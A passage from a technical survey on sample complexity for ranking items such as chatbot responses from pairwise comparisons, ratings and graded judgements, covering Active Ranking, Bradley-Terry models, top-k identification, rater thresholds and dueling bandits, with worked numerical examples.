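so $Q = \ln(1/\delta)/(2\Delta^2)$ comparisons are enough. For a gap of 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, that is about 15,000. The pollsters' rule gave 9,600 for the same gap, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. Reducing the chance of error tenfold, to 0.5%, raises the number only to about 26,500, whereas a gap one tenth as wide would raise it to 1.5 million.

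No method can avoid the $1/\Delta^2$ growth in comparisons. Heckel and colleagues prove this by imagining a second preference matrix in which one item is just good enough to cross the top-$k$ boundary. A reliable method must give different answers for the two matrices, so it needs enough votes to tell them apart. If the item's Borda score is $\Delta$ from the boundary, each of its comparisons adds at most $16\Delta^2$ to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart. The item therefore needs at least $\ln(1/(2\delta))/(16\Delta^2)$ comparisons on average. The proof covers matrices whose probabilities all lie between 3/8 and 5/8.

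### Adding up the items

If we number the items from best to worst and write $b_i$ for their Borda scores, the number of comparisons that Active Ranking needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{(b_i-b_{k+1})^2}+\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}\frac{1}{(b_k-b_i)^2}.$$

Each item is charged for its own distance from the boundary. A passive method can't tell in advance which items will be close, so it has to measure all of them as precisely as the hardest pair requires. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the simplest passive method, which counts each item's wins. It needs about

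$$\frac{n\log n}{(b_k-b_{k+1})^2}$$

comparisons, again with no assumption about the matrix, and no passive method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The table compares the two formulas for 100 items, leaving out constants and logarithms. In every row the smallest gap that matters is 0.01.

| Scores | Goal | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two items 0.01 apart at the boundary, the rest 0.2 away | Top $k$ | 22,000 | 1,000,000 |
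| All evenly spaced, 0.01 apart | Top 50 | 33,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two groups 0.01 apart, with equal scores inside each group | Top group | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All evenly spaced, 0.01 apart | Full order | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the first row, the two items at the boundary need 10,000 comparisons each and the other 98 need 25 each. In the last two rows, choosing the pairs does not reduce the number of comparisons, because every item is only 0.01 away from another item it must be distinguished from, so there are no easy items to set aside.

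Heckel and colleagues concluded that an active method would have needed far fewer answers in two online surveys about policy proposals, one for New York City and one for the OECD. They inferred this from the spread of the proposals' scores and did not rerun the surveys. A leaderboard with many near-ties would benefit less. On Arena's maths leaderboard, where the rank spread at the top is very wide, even finding the best model could require many comparisons for each of more than two dozen models.

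The table omits large factors. With the margin used in the proof and $\delta$ at 5%, Active Ranking would typically need over 5 million comparisons for the first row. The narrower margin, about a fifth as wide, would reduce this to about 200,000. Heckel and colleagues found that the narrower margin still kept errors below the permitted rate, but they tested it on only five items with well-separated scores. The advantage over a passive method stays at about 45 to 1 if both use the same margin.

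Most of the comparisons in the first row go to two items that are almost equally good. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a less demanding goal, called probably approximately correct, under which the method may return any answer within a tolerance of the best one. If a developer can accept mistakes between items less than 0.05 apart, the two boundary items need about 400 comparisons each, and the total falls from 22,000 to roughly 3,250.

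### Why Bradley-Terry saves so little

Bradley-Terry shares information between pairs, but Heckel and colleagues prove that it reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no contest has a nearly certain outcome.

Part of the explanation is that Bradley-Terry reduces the number of comparisons mainly by removing the need to estimate a probability for every pair. Active Ranking already avoids those estimates because it needs only one Borda score per item.

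The rest follows from the two-matrix argument. Suppose we raise one item's Bradley-Terry score until it just crosses the boundary. The probabilities for votes between other items stay the same, so those votes give no information about the change. The probabilities for votes that involve the item change only by an amount roughly proportional to the gap, and each of these votes still carries information proportional to $\Delta^2$. Every item therefore needs about $1/\Delta^2$ comparisons of its own, even if Bradley-Terry holds and the method uses that fact. Bradley-Terry rankings are also no easier as a class, because for any set of Borda scores that a matrix with no probabilities of 0 or 1 can produce, some Bradley-Terry matrix has the same scores.

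The theorem's minimum number of comparisons is a constant times $\ln(1/(2\delta))$ times the sum over items, and the constant shrinks when near-certain contests are allowed. For Bradley-Terry it is 0.164 if all probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, and 0.07 if they lie between 1/4 and 3/4. The same formula gives 0.0009 for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the theorem does not rule out large savings in that range.

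In the extreme case where the better item always wins, a knockout tournament finds the best of 100 items in 99 comparisons, while the sum for Active Ranking comes to about 26,000. The top two items both beat the other 98 every time, so only a direct comparison separates them, and a random opponent for one has a 1 in 99 chance of being the other. Leading chatbots are much more evenly matched. On Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning 57% of the time.

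Heckel and colleagues also compared Active Ranking with two algorithms whose guarantees cover Bradley-Terry data, using ten simulated items. Active Ranking needed fewer comparisons to find the best item unless the outcomes of the most lopsided comparisons were nearly certain. When they replaced some entries of the matrix with random numbers, the other two algorithms often failed, while Active Ranking stayed accurate. They acknowledge that this test is harsh, because the other two were not designed for such data. Still, it shows that a developer who relies on the Bradley-Terry model risks frequent failures if the data don't fit it, in exchange for reducing the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor.

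### The exact order from direct contests

Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, define the ranking differently. They assume that the items have a true order in which each item beats every lower one with probability above one half. The relevant gap $\Delta_i$ is the distance from one half of item $i$'s closest contest. Their algorithm finds the whole order with probability at least $1-\delta$, using at most a constant times

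$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\left(\ln\ln\frac{1}{\Delta_i}+\ln\frac{n}{\delta}\right)$$

comparisons.

The algorithm builds a sorted list by inserting one item at a time with binary search. It compares the new item with the middle of the list, moves to the upper or lower half, and repeats. Each step takes several votes, and the right number depends on an unknown gap, so the algorithm starts by guessing the gap. If the guess is too large, extra checks make it likely that the attempt ends with "unsure" instead of a wrong position, and the algorithm tries again with a smaller guess. No single step needs high confidence, because the algorithm can move back up the search when later votes point to an earlier mistake.

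Ren and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, so the algorithm is optimal up to a constant under two conditions. The first is strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A ranks above B and B above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The second is that either $\delta$ is very small or the gaps aren't too unequal. It is not known whether the algorithm is optimal when strong transitivity fails. The lower bound keeps its form even if the algorithm can use the fact that Bradley-Terry holds.

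The two definitions of a ranking can require very different numbers of comparisons. Suppose that among 100 responses, the better one wins every contest with probability 0.6. All the gaps in direct contests are 0.1, so the sum of $1/\Delta_i^2$ is 10,000. But neighbours' Borda scores differ by only 0.002, and the corresponding sum for Active Ranking is about 24 million. Comparisons with random opponents give almost no information about which of two neighbours is better, because both have the same chance of beating any third response.

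This large saving is compatible with the finding that Bradley-Terry hardly helps, because the example's matrix is not a Bradley-Terry matrix. Under Bradley-Terry, if each response beat the next with probability 0.6, the first would beat the tenth with probability 0.97. To avoid near-certain contests, the scores of 100 items must lie within a narrow range, which makes neighbours nearly tied in direct contests too.

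Borda ranking sometimes needs fewer comparisons than finding the true order in Ren and colleagues' sense. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C with probability 0.51 and B beats C with probability 0.90, so the true order in that sense is A, B, C. Finding it takes about 30,000 comparisons by the same rough count. Active Ranking needs about 80, but it returns B, A, C. Whoever commissions the ranking has to decide which order they want before weighing how many comparisons each method needs.

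### Removing the slack for the top k

Constants and logarithms made the difference between 22,000 and 5 million comparisons in the first row of the table. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) determines them for finding the top $k$ under Bradley-Terry and similar score models, as the error probability approaches zero.

A wrong top $k$ must swap at least one item inside the set with one outside it. For the top five of 100 items, there are 475 possible swaps of one item for another. Goldberger and Rudi treat the problem as a game in which one player divides the comparisons among all pairs of items and the other picks the swap that is hardest to rule out with those comparisons. The best division makes that swap as easy as possible to rule out. It can include pairs away from the boundary between the top $k$ and the rest, because under Bradley-Terry,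 comparing A and B with a third item also helps to order A and B.

The best division depends on the true scores, so the algorithm learns it during the run. After each vote it refits the scores and slightly adjusts each pair's share of the comparisons. It then picks the pair furthest behind its share. It stops when the votes rule out every swap strongly enough. If $\tau$ is the number of comparisons it uses, then

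$$\lim_{\delta\to 0}\frac{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}{\ln(1/\delta)}=\frac{1}{\Gamma^*},$$

where $\Gamma^*$ is the information per comparison about the hardest swap under the best division. No method that meets the error limit can do better, even by a constant factor. If $\Gamma^*$ were 0.001, for example, each tenfold reduction in $\delta$ would cost about 2,300 more comparisons. An earlier method called SEEKS had come within a factor of $\log n$ of the lower bound under somewhat different assumptions.

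The guarantee is less informative at ordinary error rates. Goldberger and Rudi ran simulations with $\delta$ at 1%, and their algorithm needed fewer comparisons than SEEKS and Active Ranking when they drew the true scores at random from a fixed range. With evenly spaced scores, their algorithm needed more comparisons as they added items, while SEEKS did not. They attribute this to the stopping rule, which requires more evidence when the scores are spread over a wider range. Even a version given the best division from the start needed more comparisons than older methods in some cases. Every algorithm returned the correct set in every run, which suggests that all of them stop later than necessary.

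### Waiting for the answers

A passive study can send out all its comparisons at once, but an active one has to wait for each round's results before choosing the next comparisons. In the first row of the table, Active Ranking with the narrower margin would run for about 90,000 rounds. At one minute per round, that would take about two months, with only two comparisons in progress for nearly all of that time.

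Much of this delay is avoidable. Active Ranking draws opponents at random, so earlier answers affect only which items are still undecided. An organiser could check the margins only each time the number of rounds doubles. The organiser would then wait for answers fewer than 20 times and would at worst need roughly twice as many comparisons. Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm is harder to run this way because it adjusts its choice of pairs after every vote.

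Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, tried Active Ranking but chose to count wins instead. He needed to rank the features of a dataset, such as the humidity or light level in a room, by how interesting it would be to make predictions from them, and he used a language model as the rater. He ran between 8 and 256 comparisons on sets of five and seven features and measured the average error in the Borda scores against estimates from 4,096 comparisons. Active Ranking was almost exactly as accurate as counting wins, but it left many pairs unresolved and was difficult to run in parallel.

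That was a sensible choice for a task this small, but the test could hardly have shown a gain. Two Borda scores can differ by at most 1, and with the margin from the proof and $\delta$ at 5%, the required lead stays above 1 until each of five items has had about 180 comparisons, or roughly 900 in total. Up to 256 comparisons, Active Ranking would therefore not have placed any item and would have sampled all the features equally, as a passive method does. The error measure also covered every feature's score, whereas an active method saves comparisons by measuring the easy items only roughly.

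Few studies with human raters can afford as many comparisons as the methods in this section require. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, note that methods which run until they reach a set confidence tend to need far more judgements than a small budget allows. They instead fix the budget and try to make the best selection within it. They measure success by the expected difference in quality between the chosen items and the true top $k$, so confusing two items of nearly equal quality counts as only a small error. They also consider assigning judgements in batches, since assigning them one at a time can involve considerable overhead.

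## Grades compared with pairwise choices

Researchers who can afford only a few judgements might save money by asking raters an easier question. For example, a rater can give a thumbs-up after reading one response instead of two. Graded judgements include ratings and graded comparisons. A rating grades a single item, such as 3 out of 5. In a graded comparison, the rater chooses the better of two items and reports how much better it is, such as slightly or much.

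### Raters with different standards

The threshold model describes how a rater turns an opinion into a grade. Every item has a hidden score, and every rater has personal cut-offs on the same scale as the scores. If there are five possible grades, each rater has four cut-offs, and the grade is one plus the number of cut-offs below the item's score. Two raters can order the items identically and still give different grades because their cut-offs differ.

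Suppose responses A, B and C have hidden scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Rater | Cut-offs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 0.40, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

If both raters grade everything, the averages are 4.5, 3.5 and 2, which put the responses in the right order. Averaging can't reverse the order here, because neither rater gives a better response a lower grade than a worse one. But raters usually see only some of the responses. If the lenient rater grades B and C and the strict rater grades A and C, B's only grade is 5 and A's only grade is 4, so B wrongly comes first.

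The usual fix is to normalise the grades by subtracting each rater's average. The lenient rater's average is 4, which leaves B at +1. The strict rater's average is 2.5, which leaves A at +1.5 and ahead again. This works because both raters graded one good response and one poor one. If the strict rater grades A and B and the lenient rater grades only C, normalising gives A +1, B −1 and C 0. C now ranks above B because normalising adjusts C's low grade as if the rater were harsh, when the response is actually poor.

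Normalising can also fail when the cut-offs are unevenly spaced. If the lenient rater's cut-offs all lay between 0.35 and 0.55, B would get a 5 and C a 1. After subtraction, B would score +2, ahead of A's +1.5. Also dividing by each rater's spread would tie A and B at +1. No correction can separate two responses if every rater gave them both the same grade.

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, argue that real differences between raters are often too complex for such corrections, and that raters often give too few grades to estimate those differences. They quote John Langford, program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful".

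Unknown cut-offs are easier to remove if ratings contain the right kind of noise. Suppose the chance of a thumbs-up is the logistic function of $s_i - c$, where $s_i$ is the item's score and $c$ is the rater's cut-off. If a rater gives one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down to items $i$ and $j$, the odds that $i$ got the thumbs-up are

$$\frac{e^{s_i-c}}{e^{s_j-c}} = e^{s_i-s_j}.$$

When a rater gives two items different yes-or-no grades, the rater's cut-off cancels, leaving a Bradley-Terry comparison. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) uses this pairing for the Rasch model, in which people of unknown ability answer test questions of unknown difficulty. Pairs with identical answers are discarded. For two items of similar quality, these make up at least half of all pairs, so one usable comparison takes at least four ratings on average.

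### The cost of unknown cut-offs

A fine ranking can require many ratings even when raters are perfectly consistent. In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) study a platform whose raters agree on the order of the items and never make mistakes. Each rater gives a thumbs-up to items that score above their personal cut-off and a thumbs-down to the rest. Item scores and rater cut-offs are random numbers between 0 and 1. Raters arrive one at a time, and the platform uses all earlier answers to choose which items each rater sees, without knowing anyone's cut-off in advance.

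The first rater can split the items into two groups, those above the rater's cut-off and those below it. Each later rater can split at most one existing group. Two items stay in the same group until a rater's cut-off falls between their scores. If the scores are 0.01 apart and cut-offs are spread evenly, only one rater in a hundred can separate the items.

Villemaud and colleagues prove that the expected number of raters needed to order items perfectly is infinite, even when there are only two. The average wait for a useful rater is one divided by the gap between the two items' scores, and random scores are close together often enough to make the overall average infinite.

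They therefore allow some error and measure it with the Spearman footrule, which adds up how many places each item is out of position. They take the largest footrule distance between any two orders that fit the groups. With $n$ items and many more raters than items, the expected error for $m$ raters is about

$$\frac{2n^2}{m}\int_0^1\frac{f_X(y)^2}{f_Y(y)}\,dy,$$

where $f_X$ and $f_Y$ are the densities of the scores and the cut-offs. The integral equals 1 if the two densities match. For 100 items, 1,000 raters then leave an error of about 20, and 10,000 raters leave an error of 2, which is one swapped pair of neighbours. With only 100 raters the error is about 130, or little more than one place per item. A rough order is cheap, and most of the cost goes on the last few corrections.

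Each rater must answer at least once, so 10,000 raters means at least 10,000 ratings. The algorithm that Villemaud and colleagues propose uses several ratings per rater, because it has to search for each new cut-off. If raters compared items instead, again without mistakes, a standard sorting algorithm would order all 100 items exactly with fewer than 600 answers. Ranking from ratings takes more answers because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down shows a difference between two items only if the rater's cut-off falls between them, and because the platform can't tell which raters are useful without asking them for ratings.

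The number of raters needed falls in proportion to the number of cut-offs. A five-point scale has four cut-offs per rater, so it needs 2,500 raters instead of 10,000. More raters are needed when the cut-offs match the scores poorly. If nearly all the responses are in the top fifth of the scale while the cut-offs are spread evenly, the integral is about 5, and the same accuracy takes five times as many raters. This could easily happen with good chatbots, where most responses deserve a thumbs-up. Asking whether a response is better than a typical good one would move the cut-offs closer to the responses' scores.

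The contrast with sorting assumes that a rater can order any two responses, however close, so it is sharper than it would be in practice. Real raters can't do this, and noisy comparisons need about $1/\Delta^2$ votes to order two responses with a gap of $\Delta$ between them. Villemaud and colleagues expect noise to make ranking from ratings harder too. But with logistic noise, each pair of ratings from the same rater is a Bradley-Terry comparison, so the advantage of asking for comparisons directly might shrink to a constant factor.

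### When the size of a score helps

Wang and Shah reach a seemingly opposite result. Their reviewers can give any number as a score. Each reviewer has an unknown calibration function, which can have any shape as long as a better item gets a higher score. An adversary may choose the functions, though not round by round.

Suppose two reviewers each score one of two responses, assigned at random. No reviewer has seen both, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than toss a coin. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule, such as picking the higher score, is guaranteed to beat the coin either. A randomised rule is. It picks the response with the higher score with probability

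$$\frac{1+w(|y_1-y_2|)}{2},$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores and $w$ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1, such as $w(x)=x/(1+x)$.

For example, suppose one reviewer would give the better response 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while the other would give them 0.3 and 0.2. If the generous reviewer grades the better response, its grade is 0.7 higher than the worse one's, and the rule picks it 71% of the time. If the generous reviewer grades the worse response, the better one's grade is 0.4 lower, and the rule picks the better one 36% of the time. The average is 53%.

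This works for any calibration functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. If $b$ is the quality of the better response and $c$ that of the worse one, its leads under the two assignments add up to

$$[f_1(b)-f_1(c)]+[f_2(b)-f_2(c)],$$

and both brackets are positive. If one assignment is misleading, the other must point the right way by a larger margin, and the rule trusts larger margins more.

Both results can be true because they concern different scales and different alternatives. On a continuous scale, a reviewer never gives two unequal responses the same score. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades, both brackets are often zero, and the advantage disappears. Wang and Shah also compare scores with the rankings the same reviewers could give, which contain no information in this example. Villemaud and colleagues compare ratings with the choice of one rater who sees both items, and a single error-free choice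 would show with certainty which item in the example is better.

Wang and Shah's result is a reason to keep the numerical values of existing scores, especially if no rater saw both items. It is weak evidence for collecting new scores, because the advantage over a coin toss can be arbitrarily small. They also limit their claim to careful work such as peer review, because a hurried worker's scores may contradict the order that worker would give.

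### Asking how much better

Graded comparisons avoid the problem of lenient raters, because the same person judges both responses. However, *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) shows that adding up these grades can make a ranking worse. Grades seem to provide more information than plain votes because they can break ties. If one rater finds A much better than B and another finds B slightly better than A, the plain votes are tied but the grades favour A.

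In their model, a grade $k$ is positive if the first item wins and negative if it loses, and its size runs from 1 to $K$. There are no ties. For two items whose scores differ by $\gamma$,

$$P(\text{grade}=k)\propto e^{\phi(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,\gamma)}\cdot e^{\psi(k)} .$$

Here $\phi$ is an increasing function with $\phi(-x)=-\phi(x)$, and $\psi$ sets how common each grade size is, whichever item wins. If $\phi(\gamma)=\gamma/2$, the winner follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The gap $\gamma$ appears only in the factor that depends on the winner, so the size of a grade doesn't depend on the gap. Under this model, raters say "much better" as often about near-ties as about mismatches, and adding up the grades weights each vote by a random number unrelated to the gap.

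Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability 0.6, and grades of size 1, 2 and 3 are equally common.

| | Mean | Variance | Variance / mean² | Votes for a 95% chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only (+1 or −1) | 0.2 | 0.96 | 24.0 | 65 |
| Full grades | 0.4 | 4.51 | 28.2 | 76 |

Using grades doubles the mean but raises the variance more than fourfold, so averaging grades takes 17% more votes to be as reliable as counting winners. With either method, the chance of error falls exponentially with more votes. Xu and colleagues prove that it falls faster when counting winners, so the ratio of that method's error rate to the error rate with grades goes to zero. The same holds for a full ranking of $n$ items by total score. With few votes, grades can still do better, probably because counting winners sometimes produces a tie and leaves the order undecided.

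The loss depends on the pattern of grades. Xu and colleagues work out the worst case among patterns in which larger grades are never more common than smaller ones. In that case, with five sizes, 76% of grades have size 1 and each of the other sizes accounts for 6%. Averaging then needs about 56% more votes to order a near-tie. If every grade has the same size, there is no loss.

In simulations with 10 or 20 items and grades of up to five sizes, counting winners gave a more accurate ranking in every setting. The simulations generated the grades from the model, so they confirm the theory but don't show that people grade this way. Xu and colleagues also tested human data from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, by treating the difference between one user's ratings of two films as a graded comparison. They used 70% of the users who had given the two films different ratings to estimate which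 film was better, and predicted the preferences of the other 30%. Counting winners predicted better, and the difference was highly significant.

The MovieLens test favours winner counts, however, because it scores each prediction only on whether it has the right winner. If 60% of users slightly prefer one film and 40% strongly prefer another, the first film is the better guess for the next user's choice, even if the second has the higher average rating. The test shows that grades predict majorities poorly, but it does not show which film should rank higher.

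The conclusion also depends on the estimator. Under this model, the sizes would not affect a maximum-likelihood fit, because they don't change the likelihood of any score. Collecting grades therefore does harm only if they are averaged.

Most of all, the conclusion depends on the assumption that size and gap are unrelated. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, use a model in which

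$$P(\text{grade}=r)\propto f(r)\,e^{r(s_i-s_j)},$$

where $f$ describes how common each grade is when the items are equally good. Strong grades become more common as the gap widens, so their size is informative. If sizes 1, 2 and 3 are again equally common between equal items, the penalty reverses exactly for near-ties, and dropping the sizes costs about 17% more votes.

Xu and colleagues found that large differences were rarer than small ones in basketball scores, film ratings, and GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers. This supports the idea that strong grades are rare, but it doesn't show whether they become more common as the gap in quality widens. In basketball they probably do, because a team should win by more against a much weaker opponent.

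### Spending one budget on both formats

A budget can also be split between ratings and comparisons. Fageot and colleagues combine the two by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score is also estimated. In their simulations with 100 items, mixing the formats did not help when both cost the same and every item mattered equally. It helped when comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings, errors about the top items counted most, and early ratings decided which items to compare. In one case with a very large budget, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. Giving each format at least a tenth of the budget was enough to achieve this gain.

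All the simulated raters shared one neutral point, which removes the problem that Villemaud and colleagues identified. Simulations of ratings often make this simplification. For example, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, and they produced the 1-to-10 ratings from a single scale for each environment.

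The fixed-budget method of Goldberger and Rudi chooses between a thumbs-up rating and a comparison at every step. It keeps an estimate of each item's quality $\theta_i$, along with its uncertainty, and sets a boundary $a$ so that it expects $k$ items to lie above it. If $S$ is the current top $k$, the expected loss from misplaced items is

$$\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}\left[(a-\theta_i)^+\right]+\sum_{i\notin S}\mathbb{E}\left[(\theta_i-a)^+\right],$$

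where $x^+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. The method picks the rating or comparison that should reduce this loss most per unit of cost. An item exactly on the boundary with a standard deviation of 1 adds 0.40 to the loss. One that is two standard deviations away, on the side where the method has placed it, adds only 0.008, so the method spends little on items whose place is already clear.

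The boundary moves with the estimates. If it were fixed, ratings would count as informative for showing that all the items are better than expected, even though that doesn't change their order.

Near the end of the budget, the method switches to the knowledge gradient, which picks the judgement that would most improve the selection if collection stopped right after it. This rule works poorly in the early rounds because often no single answer can change the top $k$, and every possible judgement then gets a value of zero.

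Goldberger and Rudi tested the method on simulated raters who were right 75% of the time on ratings and 85% on comparisons. The tests used 10 to 160 items and a budget equal to four ratings per item. Each comparison counted as two or three ratings. With 40 items and comparisons counted as three ratings, the whole budget would cover 160 ratings or 53 comparisons. The method typically used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings and then moved to comparisons near the boundary. The table shows the loss in quality from choosing the wrong items, relative to this method.

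| Alternative | Loss relative to the adaptive mix |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 1.3 to 16 times |
| Half the budget on ratings, then comparisons | 9% lower to 29% higher |
| Knowledge gradient throughout, with a fallback when it stalls | Higher in 23 of 24 cases, by up to 281% |
| RateRank, an earlier method for mixing the formats | 1.7 to 12 times |

Comparisons alone did about as well as a mix of comparisons and ratings when each comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings. When each used as much as three, the loss grew by between 57% and 167% with comparisons alone and by between 43% and 88% with the mix. Much of the mix's benefit seems to come from screening items with ratings before comparing the highest-rated ones, since the simple half-and-half schedule often did nearly as well as the full method.

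Differences between raters' cut-offs had no clear effect on the loss in the three cases tested. This fits the result on unknown thresholds, because the method uses ratings only for a rough order and comparisons for the close decisions. Wrong assumptions about raters' accuracy could matter more. When raters were right 85% and 90% of the time but the method assumed 75% and 85%, the loss was 41% higher for 80 items and 74% higher for 160 than with the correct figures. Collecting the judgements in 32 batches raised the loss by 5% to 8%, and collecting them in four raised it by 31% to 145%. None of these tests used human raters.

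### Choosing a format

Ratings are worth their cost when a rough order is enough, for example to discard the worst half of a large set of responses. Comparisons are better for ordering responses of similar quality. To pick the best few, a reasonable rule from these simulations is to use comparisons alone if each costs no more than about two ratings. If each costs as much as three or more ratings, the organiser should spend about half the budget on ratings and the rest on comparing the highest-rated responses.

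Researchers disagree about whether comparing responses takes more effort than grading them, so the organiser has to measure the effort each requires. Fageot and colleagues consider comparisons more demanding, while Villemaud and colleagues cite studies in which raters found them easier. A short trial in which the same people use both formats would show how long each takes. When responses are long, raters spend most of their time reading, so a rater who has just compared two responses can also grade both in little extra time.

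It makes sense to ask raters how much better the winner is only if the question adds little time. Before using their answers, an analyst should check whether raters report large differences more often on pairs where most of them agree on the winner. If they don't, the ranking should count only which response won.

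## Choosing pairs round by round when preferences are fixed

Suppose a company has ten chatbot models and shows each live user answers from two of them. The user picks the better answer, and the company uses that vote to choose the pair of models for the next user. Every user reads both answers, so the company wants both to be good even while it is still learning which model is best.

This is a dueling bandit problem. The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. In the ordinary bandit problem, a gambler chooses one machine per round and sees only what that machine pays.

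Assume that raters are stochastic, so one preference matrix $P$ holds throughout, and that one of the $K$ items, $i^*$, is the Condorcet winner. The gap of item $i$ is $\Delta_i = P(i^*,i)-\tfrac12$. Adding up the regret item by item instead of round by round gives

$$R_T = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{K} N_i\,\Delta_i,$$

where $N_i$ is the number of times item $i$ appears. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, note that when the winner meets itself, a service would display the two identical answers as one.

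### Dropping an item once another has beaten it

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, begin with a simple elimination method. It repeats three steps:

1. Among the items still in play, show the pair with the fewest comparisons so far.
2. Update the share of comparisons that each item in the pair has won against the other.
3. Drop an item if its share against any item still in play, plus a margin, is below one half.

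The margin is $\sqrt{\ln(Kt/\delta)/n_{ij}}$, where $t$ is the current round and $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. As in Active Ranking, the margin holds for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. When it holds, the method never drops the winner.

Suppose the best of ten models beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the other nine are evenly matched. With $\delta$ at 5%, the method typically eliminates a weaker model after about 1,650 comparisons with the best one, when the margin falls below 0.10. By then it has compared all 45 pairs equally often over about 74,000 rounds, adding roughly 6,700 to the regret.

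Most of that regret comes from comparisons that did not help. A weak item needs about $\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ comparisons with the winner before it drops out. The method gives it just as many comparisons with every other item in play, so it appears up to $K\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ times. Each appearance costs about $\Delta_i$, so the item's total cost is about $K\ln T/\Delta_i$. If we number the items from the smallest gap to the largest, starting with the winner, the exact guarantee is

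$$R_T \le \frac{K^2}{2}+4\sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac{(i-1)\ln(KT/\delta)}{\Delta_i}.$$

The factor $i-1$ appears because the proof assigns each round to the weaker of the two items, and item $i$ has $i-1$ items above it.

With a hundred models instead of ten, there are 4,950 pairs, and the method would typically need more than ten million rounds to drop the weak models. Like Active Ranking, it never brings back a model it has dropped, so it cannot recover if users later prefer that model.

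### What every method has to pay

Some of this cost is unavoidable. Ruling out an item with error probability $\delta$ takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\Delta_i^2)$ comparisons with the winner. Over $T$ rounds, $\delta$ has to be about $1/T$ to keep the cost of a wrong choice small. Each of these comparisons adds $\Delta_i/2$ to the regret, which comes to $\ln T/(4\Delta_i)$ for the item. Without the constant, the sum over all weak items gives the usual lower bound,

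$$\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}.$$

This sum assumes that the winner is the best opponent for ruling out a weak item, which is not always true. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, prove a more exact version. For large $T$, any method whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$, whatever the matrix, must pay at least

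$$\ln T\sum_{i\neq i^*}\ \min_{j:\,P(i,j)<1/2}\ \frac{\Delta_i+\Delta_j}{2\,d\!\left(P(i,j),\tfrac12\right)},$$

where $d$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coin tosses with those probabilities. The minimum picks the cheapest opponent that beats item $i$.

In one example, the winner beats each of three other items 60% of the time, and those three form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time. Ruling out a weak item by comparing it with the winner adds $2.48\ln T$ to the regret. Comparing it with the item that beats it 90% of the time adds only $0.27\ln T$, because it takes far fewer comparisons, even though each one shows two weak items instead of one.

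Such cases seem to be uncommon in practice. Komiyama and colleagues tested six ranking functions from a search engine and found that, for each of the other five, the winner was the opponent that added the least regret. In a test with sixteen functions, a different opponent was sometimes better, but using the winner anyway raised regret by less than 1.2% on average.

A similar shortcut can save votes when the only goal is to name the winner. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, weigh the votes needed to find a strong opponent for each weak item against the votes needed to confirm that the item loses to it. Suppose the best of 100 items beats each of the others only 51% of the time, but each of the others loses to a dozen items 90% of the time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, comparing every item with the winner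 would take about 990,000 votes, while searching for strong opponents would take about 6,000.

Before 2022, no method had matched the sum $\sum \ln T/\Delta_i$ for general matrices without large extra terms. According to Saha and Gaillard, the guarantees of the earlier algorithms RUCB and MergeRUCB contain a term of order $K\ln T/\Delta_{\min}^2$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm matches the lower bound as $T$ goes to infinity, but its guarantee has extra terms that grow with $K^2$ and $1/\Delta_{\min}^2$, which can dominate in shorter runs.

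The squared gap matters most in a near-tie. If one of nine weak items has a gap of 0.01 and the other eight have gaps of 0.2, the sum of $1/\Delta_i$ is 140, but $K/\Delta_{\min}^2$ is 100,000. A near-tie should not have this large an effect, since users lose very little when they see the second-best item. Saha and Gaillard's elimination method avoids the squared gap but still has an extra factor of $K$.

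### One learner for each side

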